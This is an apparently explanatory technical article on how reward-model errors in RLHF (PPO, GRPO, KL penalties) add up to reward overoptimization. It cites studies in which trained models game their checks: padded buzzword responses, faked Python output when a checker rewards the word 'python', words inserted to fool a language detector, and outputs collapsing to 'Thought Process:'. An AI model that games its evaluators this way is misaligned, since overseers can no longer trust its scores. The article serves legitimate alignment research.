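# Reward-model error in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and uncertainty-weighted updates

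## Learned rewards, critics and policy updates

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning takes place after a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure rates each response, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make highly rated responses more likely. For some tasks, a program can score responses by comparing a final answer with a known one or running unit tests on code. Nobody can write such a program to judge whether a response is helpful or well argued, so developers collect human or AI judgements and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. When the judgements come from people, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

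Reward models make errors, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely whether or not their scores are correct. Some methods address this by estimating how uncertain each score is and giving uncertain scores less weight.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The usual raw material is a comparison: a rater sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their strengths:

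$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have the same reward, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Developers usually build the reward model by adding to a language model a small layer that reads its last internal state and outputs a single number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They then minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points has almost no effect on the parameters (a weight of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1), while a pair it ranks wrongly by 3 points has a weight of 0.95. Most developers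 make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

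In practice, the offsets carry some information about quality. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six open reward models to select the top 30% of responses from a pool spanning many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score, measured on separate reference responses, left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but made the selected set worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Three of the models were trained on ratings of single responses, with a loss that constrains each prompt's average score. The other three were trained on comparisons, with a loss that leaves the offset free, and their selections still got worse, by 0.15 to 0.33 points. Developers who train on comparisons can constrain the offset too. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, includes a training term that pulls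 the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A free offset is mostly harmless in policy training, because the update compares responses to the same prompt, but it matters when someone applies one rule, such as a single cut-off, to raw scores from different prompts.

### The policy gradient and the advantage

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, spell out the correspondence. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is typically zero until the response ends. Training climbs the gradient of the expected reward $J$:

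$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The advantage $A_t$ multiplies this term, so the parameters move along that direction when $A_t$ is positive and against it when $A_t$ is negative, and they move further when its magnitude is larger.

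The simplest version of the method uses the raw reward as $A_t$. This gives the correct gradient on average, but the estimate is noisy. If three responses to a prompt score 5, 6 and 7, the update pushes up the probability of all three, though only the differences between their scores are useful. Subtracting a baseline of 6 leaves −1, 0 and +1. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. It also removes the arbitrary offset in the prompt's rewards. Formally, the advantage is $Q - V$, the expected reward after taking this action minus the expected reward from this state in general. Both quantities must be estimated, and the two most common algorithms differ mainly in how they do this.

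### PPO and its critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns its baseline with another network, called the critic or value function, which is often as large as the policy. At every token, the critic predicts the reward still to come. Lambert gives the example of a response that earns a reward of 0.73. The critic's predictions rise from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last, so the advantages fall from 0.28 to zero. Like the reward model, the critic is a learned evaluator and can make errors. If it had predicted 0.90 at the first token, the advantage there would have been −0.17, and PPO would have discouraged that token even though the response earned the same reward.

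PPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. It tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and stops pushing the ratio further once it has moved more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours. If that fraction is 0.2, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the token is 20% more likely. This limit, called clipping, does not correct an advantage that has the wrong sign.

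### GRPO, with one group worked through

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives two reasons for dropping the critic. A second network of that size costs a great deal of memory and computation. And because the reward model usually scores only the finished response, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs) and standardises their rewards:

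$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ then receives the same advantage $A_i$.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of four responses to a prompt asking for a brief and practical tip. One response gives such a tip and scores 8.0. Another, padded with bold type and repeated buzzwords, scores 20.0. The group mean is 9.0, and the advantages of these two responses are −0.15 and +1.66, respectively. These figures are consistent with scores of 5.5 and 2.5 for the other two responses, which give a standard deviation of 6.64. The last column of the table shows what the advantages would be if the padded response had scored 4.0, which lowers the mean to 5.0 and the standard deviation to 2.03.

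| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Advantage if the padded response scores 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise tip | 8.0 | −1.0 | −0.15 | +1.48 |
| Second response | 5.5 | −3.5 | −0.53 | +0.25 |
| Third response | 2.5 | −6.5 | −0.98 | −1.23 |
| Padded response | 20.0 | +11.0 | +1.66 | −0.49 |

One wrong score reverses the sign of three of the four advantages, including that of the best response, whose score was correct. Making the wrong score more extreme would add little to the padded response's advantage, since no advantage in a group of four can exceed $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. But it would bring the other three advantages closer together, until the policy could learn almost nothing from the differences between them.

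Standardising can also do harm when the scores barely differ, because it magnifies small gaps. Scores of 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 yield advantages of 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. The top and bottom scores are only 0.2 points apart, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 55% preference, but their advantages differ by 2.83. In the group with the padded response, the top and bottom scores are 17.5 points apart and their advantages differ by only 2.64. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division by the standard deviation for a related reason. The division gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Leaving it out weakens the signal from hard prompts on which only one or two attempts succeed, and those prompts may be the most instructive.

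### The KL penalty and its optimum

Both algorithms usually carry a charge for moving away from the starting policy, or reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average over the trained policy's own responses of the log of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

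where $\beta$ sets the price. PPO implementations commonly deduct the charge from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likens the penalty to PPO's limit on step size. The two have different anchors, though: the limit holds the policy near the one that wrote the latest batch, and the penalty holds it near the one that began the run.

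This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal because, for a given prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes $Z(x)$ but not $\pi^*$.

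The exponential makes the optimal policy very sensitive to $\beta$. If the starting policy finds two responses equally likely and their scores differ by 1 point, the optimal policy prefers the higher-scoring one by about 7 to 1 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that was initially a thousand times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its score is only 0.69 points higher, whether that difference is real or a reward-model error.

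Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety in the policy's output. The policy's distance from its starting point is at best a rough guide to the reward model's accuracy. The penalty is the same for a move towards a response with a reliable score as for an equal move towards one whose score is a guess. According to Lambert, many developers who train on mathematics or code with automatic checks have turned the penalty off entirely.

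### Proxy reward, true reward and error

Write $\hat r$ for the score that the reward model gives, the proxy reward, and $r^*$ for the true reward, the quality that the developers actually want. The difference is the reward error $e$:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

No one observes $r^*$, so experimenters judge a run by a stand-in, the gold reward, which may be a stronger reward model, a panel of human raters or an exact check. Overoptimization begins when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Automatic checks can also be wrong. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that unit tests never cover everything a program should do.

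Subtracting a group mean splits the advantage in the same way as the reward:

$$\hat r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\hat r) = \big(r^*_i - \operatorname{mean}(r^*)\big) + \big(e_i - \operatorname{mean}(e)\big)$$

Reward-model error affects the update only when it differs between responses to the same prompt, because an error they all share cancels out. If the difference in error is larger than the real difference in quality and has the opposite sign, the update is spurious, meaning it moves the policy in a direction that the real difference in quality does not support.

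The harm from reward errors depends on whether they follow a pattern or are random noise. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which rewards carry no information about correctness. Under the plain policy gradient, the expected update from such rewards is zero, because a reward unrelated to the response multiplies a term that averages to zero. Any single batch still changes the policy, so noise wastes samples and makes training unsteady, but larger batches average it out.

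Systematic error correlates with some feature of the response, such as length, bold type or a confident tone. It biases the update from every batch in the same direction, so the policy can learn to produce that feature. A larger batch makes the update more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The padded response above looks like an example.

Some reward-model errors are harmless. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that a wrong score for a response the policy almost never produces has a negligible effect over a limited period of training. Scoring a mediocre response too low can speed up learning, because it keeps the policy from settling on that response.

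### Lack of data and disagreement among raters

Developers cannot determine a reward model's error from its score alone, but they may be able to estimate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, because it was trained on too few comparisons of the relevant type, or none. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however well the model is trained, here because two careful raters may prefer different answers.

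*RewardUQ* describes the standard way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose several reward models, each consistent with the data, predict the probability $p$ that a rater prefers response A to response B. The total variance of the rater's verdict is the variance of $p$ across the models (epistemic) plus the average of $p(1-p)$ (aleatoric). If three models all predict 0.5, meaning that raters will split evenly, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the total is still 0.25, of which about 0.11 is epistemic. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but more comparisons would probably change it only in the second.

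The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on modelling choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry assumption, each response has one definite reward and all the randomness lies in the rater's choice, so a reward score has only epistemic uncertainty. Other researchers assume that the reward itself varies and train the network to predict a variance along with the score. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that, in general, a change of context can turn one type of uncertainty into the other. Rater disagreement that looks irreducible may become predictable once the model's input includes the rater's identity.

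More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) identifies a kind that no amount of data from the same source can remove, though a single sample from another source can. For example, if the better answer in every comparison is also the longer one, a million more such pairs will not show whether raters care about quality or length. Comparing a short, good answer with a long, bad one would begin to separate the two explanations.

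Acting on either estimate also assumes that large errors occur where the estimated uncertainty is large. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states this assumption as a premise of its method. The assumption can fail, most obviously when several reward models trained on the same flawed comparisons agree on a wrong score.

In their standard forms, neither PPO nor GRPO uses estimates of how reliable a reward score is. When computing the advantage, they treat a score backed by thousands of similar comparisons the same way as a score for a kind of text that no rater ever saw. The KL penalty does not distinguish between the two either. The practical question is therefore how much each score should change the policy, given its reliability.

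## How reward-model errors build up into spurious updates

One wrong score does limited damage because each update changes the policy only slightly. But a training run makes hundreds or thousands of updates, so the total damage depends mostly on whether later batches cancel the error or repeat it.

### True reward and error in the policy gradient

The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, and the policy gradient is linear in the reward, so the gradient splits into the same two parts:

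$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\hat r] = \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[r^*] + \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[e]$$

The first part points towards better responses. The second points towards responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose each scoring adds fresh noise, a new random number with mean zero that is unrelated to the response. The second part is then zero on average, and the noise only adds variance. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove that when the whole response counts as one action, the added variance is at most $\sigma^2 W^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $W^2$ is the average squared length of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and $N$ is the number of responses in the batch.

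A trained reward model behaves differently. Its parameters usually stay frozen while the policy trains, so it gives the same response the same score every time. The error is then a fixed function $b(x,y)$ of the prompt and response, with a gradient of its own. Timor and colleagues write the expected squared error of the estimated gradient $\tilde g$, compared with the gradient $g$ of the true reward, as

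$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde g - g\|^2 = \frac{V}{N} + \big\|\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[b]\big\|^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of an estimate from a single response. Larger batches shrink only the first term. With unlimited samples, training would follow the gradient of $r^* + b$ exactly.

Scoring the same response repeatedly doesn't reveal an error that is the same every time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, wrote 60 travel plans for groups of travellers, produced 55 rewordings of each with the same content, and had language models score them from 1 to 10. One of the judges, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical text an identical score, so a repeat test would have suggested that it had no noise. Yet changing the order in which one plan discussed its travellers moved the score from 3.5 to 5.5. A policy controls the order in which it discusses the travellers,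 so it can learn whichever order scores best.

Random mistakes in a pass/fail check differ slightly from additive noise. A mistake can only lower the score of a correct answer and only raise the score of a wrong one, so its average isn't zero. As *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows, random flips shift the mean reward and weaken the advantages. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, give the factor by which the average gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks:

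$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Here $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If both are 20%, the gap shrinks to 60% but keeps the same sign. In one reviewed experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of questions, where $J$ is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. So random error is usually tolerable, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will be.

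### The chance that an advantage has the wrong sign

A reward error does the most direct harm when it reverses the sign of an advantage. Zheng and colleagues calculate how often this happens in GRPO when every score carries independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Subtracting the group mean also subtracts a little of each response's own noise, so the noise left in the advantage has variance $\sigma^2(1 - 1/G)$, where $G$ is the group size. For a response whose true reward is one standard deviation from the group mean, the probability of the correct sign is

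$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\text{variance of true reward within the group}}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.

In a group of eight, when noise varies as much as true quality (an SNR of 1), a response one standard deviation from the group mean has a 0.86 probability of getting an advantage with the correct sign, so about one such response in seven gets the wrong sign. At an SNR of 0.5, the probability falls to 0.78. Most responses are closer to the mean, where errors are more common. At a quarter of a standard deviation and an SNR of 1, the probability is about 0.61. Zheng and colleagues regard the formula as a best case because real judges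 also have systematic biases, such as favouring longer answers.

With an error rate of one in seven, correct updates outnumber wrong ones and training still moves in the right direction, provided the errors are random and independent each time. But if the reward model consistently misjudges a certain kind of response, the same wrong update recurs whenever the policy produces one.

### A thousand updates with the same error

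An idealised update rule shows how large the difference becomes. Suppose each update adds the step size $\eta$ times the proxy reward to every response's log-probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Take two equally good, equally likely responses, A and B, and let the reward model overrate A by 0.5. With a step size of 0.01, after 1,000 updates the log-odds of A over B have moved by

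$$\eta\, T\, e = 0.01 \times 1000 \times 0.5 = 5$$

and the policy prefers A by $e^5$ to 1, or about 148 to 1 (the $e$ in this last expression is the mathematical constant). Now replace the fixed error with fresh noise of standard deviation 0.5 in the gap between the two scores. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is

$$\eta\, \sigma \sqrt{T} = 0.01 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.16$$

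which changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.17. Fixed error grows in proportion to the number of updates, and fresh noise grows with its square root.

After $T$ updates under this rule, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\eta T \hat r)$, which is also the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$, or 0.1 in the example. Training for longer therefore has the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

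Plain policy gradient changes the policy more slowly, because the update also depends on how often the policy produces each response. Shang and colleagues show that, for a simplified policy whose responses have no features in common, the logit of a response (its unnormalised log-probability) grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Under that rule, the fixed error in the example moves the log-odds by about 1.9, giving odds of about 6 to 1, while fresh noise moves them by about 0.08. A response that starts with a probability of one in a thousand would hardly move.

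Because a response's effect on the update depends on its probability, overrating is also more dangerous than underrating. An overrated response becomes more common and contributes more to the next update, at least until it dominates the policy's output, while an underrated response becomes rarer and contributes less. Shang and colleagues show that a response scoring below the policy's initial average generally does not gain probability, so a wrong score in that range usually does no harm unless the response is one of the best available.

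Language models rarely write exactly the same long response twice, which raises the question of how an error on one response can repeat. It repeats through features that responses share. In the analysis by Shang and colleagues, a response $z$ also changes the logit of another response $y$, by an amount proportional to

$$\pi(z)\, A(z)\, \langle \phi(z), \phi(y) \rangle$$

where $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing a response and the angle brackets measure how similar two descriptions are. If a reward model overrates bold type, every response with bold type pushes up the others that use it. If a frozen reward model's errors had no pattern at all across responses, the policy would meet each one about once, and they would average out much as fresh noise does. The errors that build up are therefore those the policy can reproduce in new responses.

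### Why high scores contain more error than average scores

Even random error distorts any procedure that favours high scores. The simplest is best-of-$K$ sampling, which draws $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Policy training does something similar gradually, by making responses that score above average more likely.

Suppose that true reward and error are independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward then has variance 2, and the best of 16 responses has an average score of about 2.5. Since true reward and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, they also contribute equally to the winning score: 1.25 points each. The average error across all 16 responses is zero, but the winner is there partly because its error was favourable. In general, a response with proxy reward $s$ has an expected true reward of

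$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat r = s] = \frac{\sigma_{r}^2}{\sigma_{r}^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; s$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of true reward and error. A more accurate reward model leaves less room for luck. If the error variance is 0.25, the best of 16 scores only about 1.97, but 1.58 points of that are true reward.

| Responses drawn | True reward, no error | True reward, error variance 0.25 | True reward, error variance 1 | Error in the winning score, error variance 1 |
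|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The overstatement grows with the amount of searching, but slowly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a bound that covers any errors whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. The expected overstatement of the selected response is at most

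$$\bar b(x) + \sqrt{2 v \log K}$$

where $\bar b(x)$ is an offset common to all responses to the prompt. The offset doesn't affect which response wins. The selected response's true reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most $2\sqrt{2v \log K}$ on average. For 16 responses and a variance of 1, the overstatement bound is 2.35, well above the 1.25 in the example, because it has to allow for cases in which the candidates are equally good and error alone picks the winner. Averaging several reward models reduces $v$, except for errors that they share.

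A related bound covers policy training and takes the amount of preference data into account. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model each possible response as having an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Starting from a policy that knows nothing about the rewards, with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $D$, the average gain in true reward is at most

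$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{D,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data carry no information about the rest. With 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand relevant, $\log(1+2pM)$ is about 6.4, so the gain cannot exceed about 3.6 standard deviations. Moving further than 6.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) doesn't raise that limit, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it only to about 3.8. Similar responses have similar quality, so real rewards are not independent in this way, but the predicted shape closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model.

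### Moving away from the reward model's training data

So far, the error variance has stayed constant, but in a real run it probably grows. The comparisons used to fit the reward model constrain its scores mainly on text similar to what raters saw, and, as Pan and colleagues point out, a policy in training inevitably produces responses outside that range. If the error variance in the earlier example rises from 1 to 4, the proxy reward of the highest-scoring of 16 responses rises from 2.50 to 3.95, which looks like an improvement, but its true reward falls from 1.25 to 0.79.

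Selection also speeds up the move towards unfamiliar text. Suppose half the responses in a pool are familiar, with an error variance of 0.25, and half are unfamiliar, with an error variance of 4. True quality has the same distribution in both halves. About 96% of the responses scoring above 3 are unfamiliar, because larger errors produce more extreme scores. A score of exactly 3 implies an expected true reward of 2.4 for a familiar response and 0.6 for an unfamiliar one.

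Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of this effect. One checker that works without a reference answer rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. In another study, a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, became less accurate during reinforcement learning when its developers did not update it. Most published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs. Gupta and Joshi suspect that such tests understate how often a policy will find exploitable errors, though no one has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

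The selection bound has the same weakness. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that use earlier scores to choose the next candidate, but only if, given everything seen so far, the next error still averages zero and has tails no heavier than before. A policy that has learned to write responses the reward model overrates violates this condition, so a value of $v$ measured before training can be far too low later in the run.

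### When true reward falls

The table of best-of-$K$ results shows error wasting part of the improvement, yet true reward rises in every column. The same holds for policy training under the KL penalty. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a weaker penalty means a larger $\lambda$. Differentiating the average true reward of the optimal policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\lambda \hat r)$, gives

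$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}(r^*, \hat r) = \mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}(r^*, e)$$

with the variance and covariance taken over the current policy's responses. If error and true reward are independent at the start, they stay independent, because $\exp(\lambda r^* + \lambda e)$ factors into two separate terms. The covariance is then zero and true reward cannot fall. With normally distributed error, the cost appears in the KL divergence instead. If error and true reward have equal variance, the policy has to move twice as far, measured in nats, for the same gain.

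True reward falls when $\mathrm{Cov}(r^*, e) < -\mathrm{Var}(r^*)$, that is, when the reward model overrates bad responses strongly enough. This can happen late in a run even if the early gains were real. Suppose a policy initially gives a trick answer one time in a thousand, and otherwise gives poor answers (true reward 0) and good answers (true reward 1) equally often. The reward model gives the trick answer a score of 2, although its true reward is −1, and scores all other answers correctly.

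| $\lambda = 1/\beta$ | Proxy reward | True reward | Share of trick answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 3.7% |
| 6 | 1.44 | 0.11 | 45% |
| 8 | 1.86 | −0.71 | 86% |

At first the policy improves by replacing poor answers with good ones, and answers that the reward model overrates are too rare to matter. Once most answers are good, only overrated answers can raise the score further, so more training leads to overoptimization.

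The derivation needs the average of $\exp(\lambda e)$ to be finite, which it isn't for heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

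Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that makes extreme scores slightly more common and otherwise barely differs from the starting policy. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that the starting policy's error exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. A new policy whose error exceeds 1,000 once in a hundred responses raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.15 nats. If the error instead exceeds 10,000 once in a thousand responses, the gain is similar and the divergence is 0.02 nats. In both cases at least 99% of responses are as good as before, so average true reward hardly changes. With normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats. The theorem establishes that such policies exist but not that training will find them,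 and Kwa and colleagues doubt that training with a fixed KL penalty usually would.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. Its results on random strings of tokens were less clear but still compatible with light tails. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found little to exploit. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by roughly 0.02. Bounding or clipping rewards rules out heavy tails.

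Light-tailed scores do not explain the overoptimization that other researchers have observed, and Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and true reward. The error can depend on true reward without being biased on average. In one of their examples, true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has mean zero and variance 4 for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks out mediocre responses with large positive errors. The average true reward of the selected responses never exceeds 1, although it would grow without limit if the scores were correct.

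*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the dependence directly by planting errors in an exact checker for arithmetic. Two small language models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a clean checker. Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts mostly delayed learning. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. The accuracy of one of the models, OLMo3-7B, stalled at 64% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". In the "python" case, the model had learned to write Python-like code, which it could not run, and then make up the output, rather than simply insert the word into its usual working.

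To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger as the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. They repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually became rarer and did no damage. The trick answers in the table are also rare and bad, but they take over because the table gives the exact optimum for each $\beta$. A real run samples a limited number of responses and may stop long before it reaches that optimum.

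Errors that rejected correct answers did far less harm. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

These were pass/fail checks with artificial errors, but learned evaluators have failed in similar ways. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, a language-model judge accepted empty reasoning openers, and eventually 94% of the outputs of the policy trained against it were just "Thought Process:". Against another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

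The overall error rate predicts such outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept wrong answers close to the correct one, and accuracy plateaued. When they restricted this tolerance to answers on one side of the correct value, the checker initially made fewer mistakes, but training went worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that the one-sided errors pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating the answer.

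## Measuring the gap between the learned reward and real quality

The proxy reward nearly always rises during training because the optimiser maximises it, so its curve cannot show whether the responses are getting better. Detecting overoptimization requires a second score that training never uses, measured repeatedly on the same prompts during the run.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set up the standard experiment. Human ratings cost too much to collect throughout dozens of runs, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This gold model scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and they labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3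 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. Because the gold model supplied the labels, its score is the true reward by construction, and any gap between the two scores is proxy error.

With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons led to higher gold rewards. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

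The pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. For example, when the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

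### The fitted curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold reward well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The initial policy scores zero on this scale, and one unit is a standard deviation of gold scores. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. A single value of $\alpha$ worked for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew.

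The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

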